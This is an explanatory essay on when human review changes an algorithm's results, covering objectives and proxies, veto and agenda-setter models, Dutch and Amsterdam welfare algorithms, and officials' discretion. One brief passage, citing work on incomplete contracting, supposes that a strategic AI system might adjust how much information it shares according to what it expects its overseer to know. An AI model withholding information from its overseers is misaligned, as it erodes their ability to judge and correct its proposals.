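# When human review changes an algorithm's results, and when it only ratifies a fixed objective

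## What is an optimizer's objective, and where can a person intervene?

Human review of algorithms means that a person looks at what an automated system proposes, before or after it takes effect, and may accept or change it. Welfare offices, tax authorities, courts and hospitals use some version of it, and many laws require it. Programmers now also apply it to AI models that edit files and run commands. The review may change what happens to particular people, lead to a change in the system's objective, or leave every decision as it was. An invented example is the easiest way to introduce the terms needed to tell these cases apart.

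A city's benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month and has enough investigators for 200. Software scores every claim and puts the top 200 in a queue. An officer opens each file in the queue and either approves the investigation or rejects it, but never sees the other 9,800 files.

The software is an *optimizer*, a system that searches among options for the one that scores best on some quantity. That quantity is its *objective*, here the money the office can expect to recover. The city council wants correct payments and honest claimants left alone, not recovered money for its own sake. Nobody can compute those goals from a claim form, so money recovered serves as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. The officer is the *reviewer*. Striking out an investigation is an *override*, and the override rate is the share of reviewed recommendations that the officer strikes out. To *ratify* is to approve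 while leaving both the results and the objective as they would have been without the review.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "optimizer" more strictly, only for systems that search internally using an objective they explicitly represent. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything, so it is not an optimizer, but the person who compared possible caps is. By this standard, the benefits software involves two searches. During training, a learning algorithm looks for the settings that best predict recoveries in past cases. In daily use, a sorting step picks the 200 claims with the highest predictions, and the officer sees only the output of this step.

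### Three senses of "what it is for"

There are three correct answers to what the benefits software is for. The council's declared purpose is to stop fraud while treating claimants fairly, as the law requires. The code's objective is to maximize the money recovered. The third answer is the system's pattern of results, which might be that investigations mostly affect people with irregular wages, whether or not anyone intended it.

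*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) separate a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which depends on the setting. The guidelines add that some objectives are implicit, and people can only deduce them from the system's behavior or underlying assumptions. Such deductions need care because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, one can assign a "behavioral objective" even to a brick. For example, a queue full of people with irregular wages does not show that the code contains a term for irregular wages.

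In the benefits office, two claims are enough to pull the senses apart.

| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim contains an error | 60% | 20% |
| Size of the error, if there is one | €500 | €4,000 |
| Expected recovery | €300 | €800 |
| Cost of investigating | €10 (a letter) | €400 (a home visit) |
| Expected recovery per euro spent | €30 | €2 |

If the objective is to find as many wrong claims as possible, A goes first. If it is to maximize expected recovery, B goes first, and if it is to maximize recovery per euro spent, A goes first again, though nothing about either claimant has changed. Suppose the office treats an unanswered letter as an admission. Claimants who move often or read the official language badly then become easy to recover money from, and software trained on past recoveries will move them up the queue. The software would do well on its objective even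 as the office increasingly failed to treat claimants fairly, as the law requires.

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) worked with the US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to simulate audit selection, using about 72,000 tax returns that the agency had audited at random. Each model could select 0.644% of taxpayers. Flexible models that ranked people by the chance of a misreport would have brought in about $3.6 billion a year. Ranking them by the expected amount of the misreport would have brought in $10 billion and moved audits toward high earners. When the models selected by return on audit spending, audits fell almost entirely on lower-income people, because an audit in the top income tenth can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. The IRS audits many low earners by mail and treats a failure to reply as an admission.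 Black and colleagues cite a study of mail audits of one low-income tax credit in which up to 75% ended in a finding of noncompliance because the reply was missing or insufficient, or the letter was undeliverable. These are simulations, and the team did not have the agency's actual models, but they show that the choice of objective, made before any officer opens a file, can greatly change who is audited and how much money is recovered.

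A designer can write fairness into the code. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), also about IRS audits, shows how to combine revenue, the burden of needless audits and a fair spread across incomes in one multi-objective model. Somebody still has to choose the measure of fairness and its weight, and that measure is also a proxy. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that a model cannot distinguish the proxy from the task it stands for.

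### Where people can act

People can act on the benefits system at seven points, and the officer's desk is only one of them.

| Point of intervention | In the benefits office | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | The council replaces money recovered with another quantity | The objective, and many results with it |
| Choosing data and thresholds | Analysts drop a variable, or lengthen the queue to 300 | Many results |
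| Fixing the menu of outputs | Managers add "phone the claimant" to "investigate" and "pay" | Many results |
| Approving single cases | The officer strikes out one investigation | One result |
| Hearing appeals | A tribunal restores one claimant's payment | One result, unless the ruling binds later cases |
| Feeding corrections back | Engineers retrain the software on the officer's decisions | Many results, sometimes the objective |
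| Withdrawing the system | The council switches the software off | All its results; the objective stops operating |

Legal scholars and regulators usually mean the fourth row when they write about human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) defines it as human judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision, and distinguishes it from institutional control over whether an agency should use the algorithm at all. The official's room to act at that moment depends on discretion, which computers have reshaped.

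The row on corrections covers two different uses of the officer's decisions. Engineers might use them to fix bad records, in which case the software predicts the same quantity from better data. Or they might train the software to predict which investigations the officer will approve, which makes the officer's approval the objective.

Amsterdam built a real system much like the invented one, and its short history illustrates most of the table. Smart Check scored welfare applications on 15 characteristics, using a model trained on 3,400 past investigations. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists three human steps after the software labelled an application worth investigating. One enforcement employee checked the label, another investigated, and someone in a different department made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the software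 had not labelled, which the invented officer cannot do.

Other people made the recorded changes to the model. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials chose a definition of fairness under which wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups. An advisory council that included benefit recipients objected to the whole project, and its criticism led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. Analysts then found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities nearly twice as often as those with Western ones, and reweighted the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants fared equally. Reweighting falls between two rows of the table because it changes both the data and the weighted sum of errors that training lowers. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the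 city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot.

Caseworkers' ordinary case-by-case judgments contributed to that ending because the city had arranged in advance to collect them and compare them with the software's output. During the pilot, caseworkers and the software reviewed the same applications, nearly 1,600 in all. Smart Check flagged more people than intended, was no better than a caseworker at picking out the cases that deserved flagging, and was now biased against women and Dutch nationals.

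In other cases, courts have ended the use of an algorithm. A Dutch court ruled in 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to privacy, though van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, stress that the ruling depends heavily on the facts of that case. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations come to abandon algorithms, includes SyRI and an Idaho formula for disabled people's care budgets, which was abandoned after a lawsuit. Individual appeals are a weaker signal, because people who do not know the procedure, or who fear it will count against them, do not file. Withdrawing an algorithm also does not supply a better objective. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found that their flagging was biased against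 women and Dutch nationals.

### The claim to test

The Amsterdam case suggests that approving or rejecting individual cases doesn't change the objective unless something feeds the reviewer's judgment back into it. In the hypothetical office, an officer might reject ten investigations of people flagged only for irregular wages. This helps those ten people, but the next month the software computes the same quantity from the same kind of data and flags ten more like them. Vetoes can still change results within limits, but the software keeps sorting cases the same way.

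Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a mathematical result related to this claim. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, but a machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. They illustrate this with a content feed whose owner values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four features. None can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best the owner can get is 5 of each, a total of 20. A machine that maximizes only the first two ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, a total of about 14. More generally, they prove that optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person worse off without limit, provided that sufficiently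 extreme states of the world are all either impossible or bad and that some neglected feature can fall low enough.

With regular checks added to the model, the person can switch the machine off, keep the proxy or replace it at each check. Keeping the same proxy every time produces exactly the path the machine would have taken without checks. Replacing it can guarantee gains if the person puts into the proxy the features that matter most at that moment, and revises the choice as the world changes. The guarantee also requires that the machine not waste resources and that it move slowly enough for the person to keep up.

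This supports the part of the claim about channels more than the part about single approvals. The benefits officer can only strike out individual actions and let the rest proceed, which the person in the model cannot do. The theorem also concerns optimization that continues indefinitely, and an office that investigates 200 claims a month may never get close to the point where the damage outweighs the gains.

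A reviewer who changes nothing is not necessarily a cause for alarm. If the council chose a sound objective and the software predicts accurately, the officer should approve nearly everything, and extra overrides would only add mistakes. Police in Spain followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, accepts that the high rate may reflect trust in the tool, but says it also raises doubts about whether the officers were judging independently. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections do not by themselves amount to good oversight either, and recommends reading correction rates together with reviews of actual cases.

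*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. The test is useful but needs adjusting for software that ranks cases by risk. An officer may have been right to approve an investigation that found nothing, if the evidence in the file justified opening it.

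Even a reviewer who passes the test may be unable to see the objective. For one of the models that ranked taxpayers by the chance of a misreport in the IRS simulations, only 3.5% of the selected audits would have found nothing to correct. An officer checking those audits one at a time would have had good reason to approve almost all of them. But the model selected nobody from the highest-earning fifth of taxpayers, which no single file would have shown.

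## What can a veto change while the objective stays the same?

A veto lets a reviewer reject a proposal but not write the next one. It still gives the reviewer some influence over a search, because each rejection removes an option and the machine has to propose another. In a simple model of this influence, the machine scores options by its objective, f. The reviewer values them by a different measure, v, and accepts only options whose v reaches a certain minimum. The machine proposes the acceptable option with the highest f.

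| Option | f (the machine's score) | v (the reviewer's value) | f + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| E | 2 | 10 | 12 |

A reviewer who accepts anything with a v above 0 gets A, which the machine would have picked without a reviewer. One who requires a v of at least 6 gets C, and one who requires at least 9 gets D, even though the machine still maximizes f alone. For this list of options, the owners would also get D if they changed the objective to f + v.

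The reviewer's minimum constrains the search. Engineers with two goals sometimes do this deliberately, maximizing one goal while keeping the other above a minimum. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) calls this the ε-constrained method and notes that it can reach any Pareto-optimal option, meaning one that no other option beats on one goal without doing worse on another. All five options in the table are Pareto-optimal, so the right minimum can select any of them.

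Adding the goals together is less flexible, because no weighting of f and v selects B. B beats A only if a point of v counts for more than a point of f, and in that case C, which gives up two more points of f for four of v, beats B. A reviewer who demands at least 2 gets B. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) makes the general point that weighted sums tend to miss options like B.

A floor can also be too high. A floor of 10 yields E, which has a lower combined score than D, and a floor of 11 yields nothing. A floor that suits one case may not suit the next. Suppose the next case offers only F (f of 10, v of 8) and G (f of 3, v of 9). A machine maximizing f + v would pick F, which scores 18 to G's 12, but a reviewer who kept the floor at 9 would end up with G. To match the new objective every time, the reviewer would have to compare both scores in each case and reset the floor, which is close to doing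 the search by hand.

### What steering by rejection takes

To get D from a machine that works down its list, the reviewer has to reject A, B and C. If each rejection takes effort worth 2 points of v, moving from A to D gains 8 points and takes 6, so it is worthwhile. If each rejection takes 3 points, the same move takes 9, and nothing else on the list is worth the effort either, so the reviewer does best to approve A. The two cases differ only in the effort each rejection takes, since the reviewer's values and the machine's objective are the same in both.

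The reviewer also needs to know that better options exist. Even at the lower effort of two points, rejecting A brings up B, a gain of only one point. A reviewer who sees one proposal at a time and doesn't know that C and D are further down could reasonably conclude that rejecting isn't worth the effort.

A veto can bring new claims into the queue only if the software replaces the rejected ones. In the hypothetical benefits office, software picks 200 of 10,000 claims for investigation. If a rejected claim's place stays empty, the officer can only shorten the queue. If the software fills it with claim 201, then 202 and so on, the officer can change who is in the queue, but only by working down the software's ranking. To see the claim ranked 5,000th, the officer would first have to reject 4,800 others.

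### One proposal and a fallback

Many reviewers get only one proposal. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analyzed what happens when voters are in this position. Their "agenda setter" is someone like a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget and puts a single figure to a vote. If the voters reject it, a fallback budget takes effect. The law fixes that budget, and the setter cannot change it.

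A voter who wants a budget of 50, faces a fallback of 20, and dislikes overspending as much as underspending will accept any budget from 20 to 80, because 80 is as far above the ideal as 20 is below it. The setter therefore asks for 80 and gets it, although the voter is no better off than with the fallback. The setter could get 90 if the fallback were 10, but only 60 if it were 40. If the fallback were 50 or more, no budget larger than the fallback would pass.

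The worse the fallback, the more spending a voter will approve. Romer and Rosenthal use the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, the best replacement is the same whatever the old bridge's condition, provided a new bridge is worth building. But when the department controls the proposal put to voters, those with a worse old bridge approve a more expensive replacement. In Oregon, school districts could spend up to a limit without asking voters, and the limit depended on what the district had spent in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low limit, often zero, would have higher budgets than similar districts with a high one. They also warned that requiring government programs to justify their budgets from zero every few years could strengthen the agencies, since legislators would be reluctant to let a program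 they wanted to keep lose all its funding.

For a reviewer of software, the fallback is whatever happens after a rejection. A hospital manager who rejects a computer-made staff schedule an hour before the shift may face an unstaffed ward, and so will sign almost anything. If last week's schedule is available as a replacement, the same manager can be more selective. The minimum in the five-option model also comes from the fallback. If a rejection leaves the reviewer with nothing and no further proposal follows, A is better than nothing, so a threat to hold out for 6 is not credible.

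The setter in the model knows exactly what the voter will accept and proposes the limit of it, whereas ordinary ranking software simply puts forward its top option. People may also resist being pushed to that limit. In experiments reported in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller, 1983), a monopoly on proposals gave its holder a strong position to bargain with a voting body, but not the power to impose a favorite option. The 80 in the example is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. The experiments may not carry over to software, because a reviewer cannot bargain with a ranking that does not change after refusals.

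### When refusals bring new proposals

If more proposals can follow, the person with the veto has a reason to reject even acceptable offers in the hope of better ones. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, study a proposer who does not know what the other side wants and can keep making offers indefinitely. They find more than one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of play in which neither side gains by changing its own behavior. In one, the proposer starts with high demands and retreats quickly, and a patient vetoer ends up close to her ideal unless that ideal is extreme. In another, the proposer does about as well as he would if he could commit to a plan in advance.

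The second is possible, for example, when the fallback is 0, the proposer's ideal is 100, and the vetoer's ideal is either 40 or 70. A vetoer who wants 40 will accept up to 80. One who wants 70 prefers 80 to 100, so she will refuse 100 if she expects the proposer to come down to 80. The proposer can avoid this by first offering just under 40. The vetoer who wants 40 accepts, but the one who wants 70 refuses because the offer is slightly further from her ideal than 100 is. The proposer learns from the refusal that she wants 70, so he no longer has any reason to come down to 80. He offers 100 and she accepts. If the vetoer is more than two-thirds likely to want 70, the proposer does better this way than by offering 80 to everyone.

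A refusal reveals information, and the proposer in this example uses it against the person refusing. A machine that works down a fixed list cannot do that, because it moves from A to B whatever the reason for the rejection. Patience is therefore safer against the machine than against a person who adapts.

The proposer can also offer several options at once. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that a proposer who is unsure what will pass may do best to let the vetoer choose anything between the fallback and the proposer's ideal. The vetoer then often gets what she wants. When the two sides are more likely to agree, a veto is less of a risk, so the proposer offers a narrower range.

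In the five-option model, a screen showing all five options would let the reviewer pick D without rejecting anything, and would also supply the missing knowledge. A screen showing only A and B would limit the reviewer to a v of 2. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly observes that in research teams that include AI, whoever controls which hypotheses or alternatives others see can shape a decision without having the final say. Romer and Rosenthal traced their setter's power to the same source, which they called "barriers to entry" in the formulation of alternatives.

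ParetoChat, the system in Ceyhan's paper, lowers that barrier. A user describes in ordinary language what they would like more or less of, a language model turns the request into settings such as weights or floors, and an optimizer runs again and returns a new candidate. The user can reject it and ask for another. Each request does more than a veto because it changes the quantity that the optimizer maximizes in that run, but the user still cannot add new goals or change the rules of the underlying problem. When Ceyhan tried the system on past cases of assigning couriers to orders at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, it sometimes mistranslated what the user wanted. Ceyhan therefore argues for showing users the settings so that they can correct them.

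### Why the better-informed party often decides

All of this assumes that the reviewer can tell A from D. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical until someone investigates them, and some of the projects would be very harmful. If the boss has investigated, she picks the project she likes best. If she hasn't, she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and the recommendation will probably benefit her. In that case the subordinate has real authority, even though the boss holds the formal authority.

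Suppose a boss learns enough to judge 20% of cases and her subordinate, independently, learns enough to judge 90%. She decides 20% of cases herself and approves the subordinate's recommendation in another 72%. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. If the boss's favorite project is worth 100 to her and the subordinate's is worth 60 on average, she can expect about 63 per case, before counting the effort of investigating. If she refused everything she had not checked herself, she could expect only 20. Approving without checking, which Aghion and Tirole call rubber-stamping, is therefore sensible for her, even though she accepts many projects she would have changed had she known more.

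Overload and urgency both make rubber-stamping more common. A boss with many subordinates has less time for each, and one who has to decide quickly investigates less before approving. Overruling is rarer still when decisions are reviewed after they take effect, because reversing them has its own cost. If stopping a half-finished investigation wastes €300, a benefits officer who thinks the investigation was a mistake has reason to let it continue unless more than €300 is at stake.

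An uninformed boss can still use her formal authority if her subordinate can produce evidence she can check. She can withhold approval until he has ruled out the projects that would harm her. An officer who doesn't know which claims are worth investigating could similarly refuse any file that doesn't show why the software selected it. This works only if the officer has the right to demand such evidence and the time to read it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats approval as substantive only when the person approving can inspect the relevant evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice.

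In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a subordinate works harder to find good projects when he expects his boss not to interfere, which gives her a reason to hold back. Ranking software does not reduce its effort when an officer overrides it, so this argument for a hands-off reviewer does not apply. It could apply to AI systems that act strategically. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests, more speculatively, that what such a system expects a person to know could affect how much information it shares.

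Aghion and Tirole suggest that one way to measure real authority is to count how often a boss overrules subordinates, but they add that the count needs correcting because subordinates may not propose what they know will be rejected. The constraint model gives an extreme case. If engineers program the reviewer's minimum of 6 into the machine in advance, its first proposal is C. The reviewer never rejects anything, yet the outcome is C instead of A, which would have won without a reviewer.

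### Rejecting compared with editing

Some reviewers can rewrite a proposal as well as refuse it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes users who can freely modify the work of an agent (an AI model that carries out tasks through a series of actions) from those who can request changes and those who can only approve.

In a single case, editing can change more than a veto can. An editor could turn A into something the machine never listed, perhaps with an f of 8 and a v of 8, which no number of rejections would have produced. The editor also doesn't have to wait for the machine to work down to D. But editing demands more of the reviewer, who may see that A is bad without knowing how to write something better.

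A reviewer's edit changes one case but not what the algorithm proposes for the next. If 100 cases a month all offer the same five options, and a reviewer has time to change ten of them from A to D, total v rises from 100 to 180. Maximizing f + v instead would put all 100 cases at D, raising total v to 900 and reducing total f from 1,000 to 500. Engineers could get the same result without changing the objective by writing the reviewer's minimum v of 9 into the software as a rule for every case. The rule would reach all 100 cases because it isn't limited by the reviewer's time.

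Some tools carry edits into later sessions. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a system where an AI agent submits draft emails, plans and code to a web page, and a person can edit them before the agent acts on them. The corrections can optionally be saved to the agent's memory, where they may improve later drafts without retraining the model. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* notes that a person's edits might be useful to a machine designed to estimate its objective from evidence, because they are clues to what people want.

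## How did computers change the discretion of public officials?

In the models of vetoes, a reviewer is free to refuse. In a real office that freedom, which legal scholars call discretion, depends on the law, on the time available and, since the 1960s, increasingly on software. Kenneth Culp Davis defined discretion broadly in *Discretionary Justice* (1969): officials have it wherever the effective limits of their authority leave room "to make a choice among possible courses of action and inaction" (quoted in Goldsmith and Yang, *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, 2025). Doing nothing counts as a choice, so a police officer who lets a speeding driver go has used discretion. Software can make the effective limits narrower than the legal ones. A statute may allow an officer to weigh anything relevant, but if the form on the screen accepts only two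 answers, the officer can in practice choose only between those.

In *The Model of Rules*, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only within a ring of restrictions. Dworkin also pointed out that the word has different senses. A sergeant told to take the five most experienced soldiers on patrol has to use judgment, while a sergeant told to take any five has no standard to apply. People also say that an official has discretion when nobody else can reverse the decision, even though the official may have very little to judge.

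Administrations need discretion because legislators cannot foresee every case and offices never have enough staff to examine each one fully. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the decisions and routines of the police officers, welfare workers and other front-line staff who exercise this discretion "effectively become the public policies they carry out". *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) gives the example of police who do not ticket drivers going slightly over the limit, which in practice raises the limit. If Lipsky is right, the same officials can change what a program pursues by deciding enough cases in the same way.

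### From the counter to the server

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that computers had taken discretion away from front-line staff in some large agencies that make thousands of similar decisions. They distinguished three kinds of organization.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What computers do | Store records | Assess cases | Run the whole process |
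| What officials do in a single case | Everything | Part of the work | Nothing, unless the citizen objects |
| Who is central to the organization | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion the law leaves to staff | Ample | Little | None |

At first, Dutch officials handled student grants case by case, deciding whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and how much to pay. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They also gave some women less, on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

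In the mid-1960s the grants office began using computers to store information and print decisions. A standard letter requires a fixed list of possible outcomes, and once the outcomes are fixed, the office can also fix the facts it asks for. Automating the letters therefore pushed the office to standardize the earlier steps. By the early 1980s, officers were still formally responsible for every application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision.

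A 1986 law removed the button, and clerks only typed in the students' forms. The computer made and printed the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. After a reorganization that began around 1996, students increasingly entered the information themselves, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear as well.

Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could settle for a warning. If the driver did not pay a ticket, a prosecutor could lower the amount or drop the case, and then a judge would look at it. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offenses from criminal to administrative law and introduced a large information system. A camera now photographs the license plate, and a central collection agency sends the fine without anyone assessing the case. Driving 15 kilometers an hour too fast costs the same whatever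 the circumstances. Prosecutors could once reduce a fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law did not permit this. The first person to consider the case is the prosecutor who hears an appeal, and few drivers appeal.

In both examples a new law came with the new software, so computers alone do not explain the change. Bovens and Zouridis say the change is most likely where the law already has an if-then form, the agency is large and centralized, and lawyers, system designers and efficiency-minded managers all want it. They leave open whether it would reach teaching, nursing or policing.

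### What the designers took over

When the student grants office automated its decisions, discretion passed to the people who turned the statute into code, because they had to choose definitions and settle what vague terms would mean. Bovens and Zouridis call these system designers, legal policy staff and computer experts the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats. The designers of the student grant system, for example, built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. The code applied that reading to every student, whereas a grants officer who misread the rules would have affected only the students whose cases they handled.

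Equal treatment was also the main benefit. If the software has no field for sewing, women cannot receive less money because they can sew. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study of comparable agencies by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on the system too heavily. This led Bovens and Zouridis to suggest that the screen-level arrangement, in which a person and a computer share each case, might be the worst of the three. Their suggestion is tentative, made in a footnote and based on one study, but it counts against assuming that some human involvement is always better than none.

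Algorithms that treat everyone equally are also rigid, and Alkhatib and Bernstein attribute this to timing. An official who meets an unfamiliar case can rethink what the rule means before deciding. An algorithm applies a boundary drawn from earlier cases, and the boundary can move only after someone has received a decision and complained. When Facebook decided to allow photos of breastfeeding, its human moderators soon had to settle whether the exception covered a baby who was not feeding, or an older child. They could discuss each new kind of photo before ruling on it. The software that later took over the detection of nudity removes such photos according to its training. Designers can correct their software, however, and officials who rethink rules as they go can also invent arbitrary ones.

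### Eighteen years later

In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) kept the main argument of Bovens and Zouridis's earlier work but found that designers' power had grown and that its effects had spread between agencies.

At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building and thinks up improvements to the software. They have no formal authority, and management has to approve their proposals, but Zouridis and colleagues conclude that the developers steer much of the work. The managers are also reviewers, and like the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, they have the right to decide but know less than the subordinates making the proposals.

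The chapter also adds data analysts, a profession the 2002 article left out. They look for patterns in the records to identify, for example, which debts are worth pursuing or which tax returns deserve a closer look. They don't handle cases or build the main systems, and Zouridis and colleagues found few checks on how they analyze the records.

Agencies had also begun to build on one another's decisions. When a Dutch child is born, the municipality registers the birth, and the record goes to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares an application for child benefit. The bank's decision then goes to another agency, whose computers start preparing an application for an additional, means-tested payment. Similarly, the tax authority's assessment becomes a person's official income, which other agencies use in their own decisions. An official at the end of such a chain receives other agencies' decisions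 as if they were facts. Mistakes are hard to remove because some systems cannot delete a withdrawn decision and can only attach a note that it was wrong.

Computers made 77% of the child benefit decisions in 2014 and about 90% of the decisions on 11 million annual tax returns. Officials still handled more than a million tax returns a year, but fraud-risk rules built into the software determined which ones. Like the officer in the hypothetical benefits office who sees 200 claims out of 10,000, these officials exercise discretion, but only over the cases the software passes to them.

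In their chapter, Zouridis and colleagues concede to critics that staff can still influence the result through the information they enter. They cite research by Frank Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar, who found that operational staff in highly automated agencies kept their freedom to interpret, but that the software concealed it.

### When software gives officials more room

Other scholars argue that software can enable discretion as well as curtail it. If a computer handles routine cases, officials have more time for difficult ones, and better information can help them decide those. Goldsmith and Yang agree, with some reservations, and conclude that AI mostly shifts discretion within a government. Their examples include SALER, a system in the Spanish region of Valencia that warns of financial irregularities in public purchasing. Civil servants treat an alert as a starting point, and are free to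 interpret it differently or override it. However, they may pay less attention to contracts that set off no alert, and being free to override alerts doesn't prevent that.

Computers' effect on discretion may depend on the kind of work. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) compared AI's use in health insurance auditing, where officials look for improper payments, with its use in policing. They found that AI's effect on discretion does not simply rise or fall as an organization moves from street level toward system level. They also warn that AI may speed up that move, even in organizations that had resisted it. Goldsmith and Yang similarly distinguish routine tasks, where AI tends to reduce discretion, from complex ones, where it can help officials use their judgment.

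Rotterdam's welfare department provides a detailed example of both effects. In *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing (2026) studied the 2021 introduction of a dashboard for work coaches, the officials who help benefit recipients find jobs. The research team interviewed 34 coaches, managers and quality officers and sat in on meetings. The dashboard lets coaches filter their clients by characteristics such as age, gender or date of last contact, but it doesn't make recommendations.

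Most coaches agreed that the dashboard helped them find clients they hadn't seen for more than three months. Coaches who liked planning also found it quicker to match people with vacancies. But the dashboard lacked details such as work experience and job preferences. Coaches could look up some of these by hand in the main database, but with about 120 clients each, they often had no time. Single mothers with young children were easy to see and got plenty of help, while one coach said it was unclear whether any single fathers needed it.

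The filters also made some questionable choices easier, so more discretion for officials isn't always good for the people they serve. Employers in the port might want men between 27 and 35, a preference that job advertisements aren't allowed to state. Coaches went along with such wishes, partly because ignoring them would have made it harder to place other clients with the same employer.

Many coaches resisted the dashboard without openly refusing to use it. They estimated that the paperwork connected with it now took 70 to 80% of their time, so they postponed entering data, entered the bare minimum or entered nothing. This protected their time with clients but left gaps in the data that everyone else used. Managers responded with weekly lists of missing data. To stay off the list, some coaches spent the first meeting with a new client filling in the required fields and waited until the second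 to get to know the person. Managers and the teams introducing the dashboard mainly chose the data, and ordinary coaches had much less influence. The fieldwork took place during the dashboard's first months and the pandemic, so some of the friction may have been temporary.

### How an event becomes a police record

Police work is often used as an example of street-level discretion, but much of it now happens at a screen. Isabelle Donatz-Fest spent nearly 200 hours with front-line staff of the Dutch police to see how they turn what happens on the street into data. She found that this work is a deeply embedded part of daily policing and that the staff's personal values shape the data. An officer called to a quarrel between neighbors might record a threat, a nuisance or nothing, and any algorithm that later uses the record starts from that choice.

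Software can influence a case before the police see it. Since 2019, victims of online trading fraud in the Netherlands have been able to use software to help them report it. According to the Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, the tool picks out basic facts, such as whether the victim has paid, and asks for any that are missing. It then advises the victim either to file the report or to do something else, such as contact a legal help desk. Victims can ignore the advice, and the police process every report filed, whatever the tool recommends. Staff therefore keep their discretion over those reports, but they have no say over a case if the victim follows advice not to file.

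Records also change after officers have written them. Leese's *Adding Government to Proof* follows crime analysts in a police department and describes the manual work of turning messy reports into data that a computer can analyze. This is difficult because courts and statistical tools need different kinds of information from the same report. System designers have reason to prefer fixed fields from the start, since a ticked box is easier to process than a paragraph. *Free text is essentially the enemy of what we're trying to achieve*, by Bradford, Aston and O'Neill, studies the people planning the move of police contact online in England and Wales, and its title suggests their attitude. But free text lets a victim mention something that the designers did not think to ask about.

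The people with the most influence over categories do not necessarily feel responsible for them. Fest (2023) found that data professionals in the Dutch police use discretion and are aware of public values, but often do not act on that awareness. They gave various reasons why they were not responsible, or were less responsible than it seemed. If front-line staff work with categories they did not choose, and the people who chose those categories feel little responsibility for them, nobody may be checking whether the categories are right.

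### Keeping the right to decide

The officer in the hypothetical benefits office has full legal power to reject an investigation. Suppose a claimant with irregular wages answered a letter late because of a hospital stay. The file has a field for late replies but none for the reason. It sorts income into "regular" and "unexplained", so the claimant's wages count as unexplained. The screen has buttons to investigate or close the case, but none to phone the claimant and ask. A careful officer who saw only this file would probably approve the investigation, but would probably reject it after also seeing a letter from the hospital.

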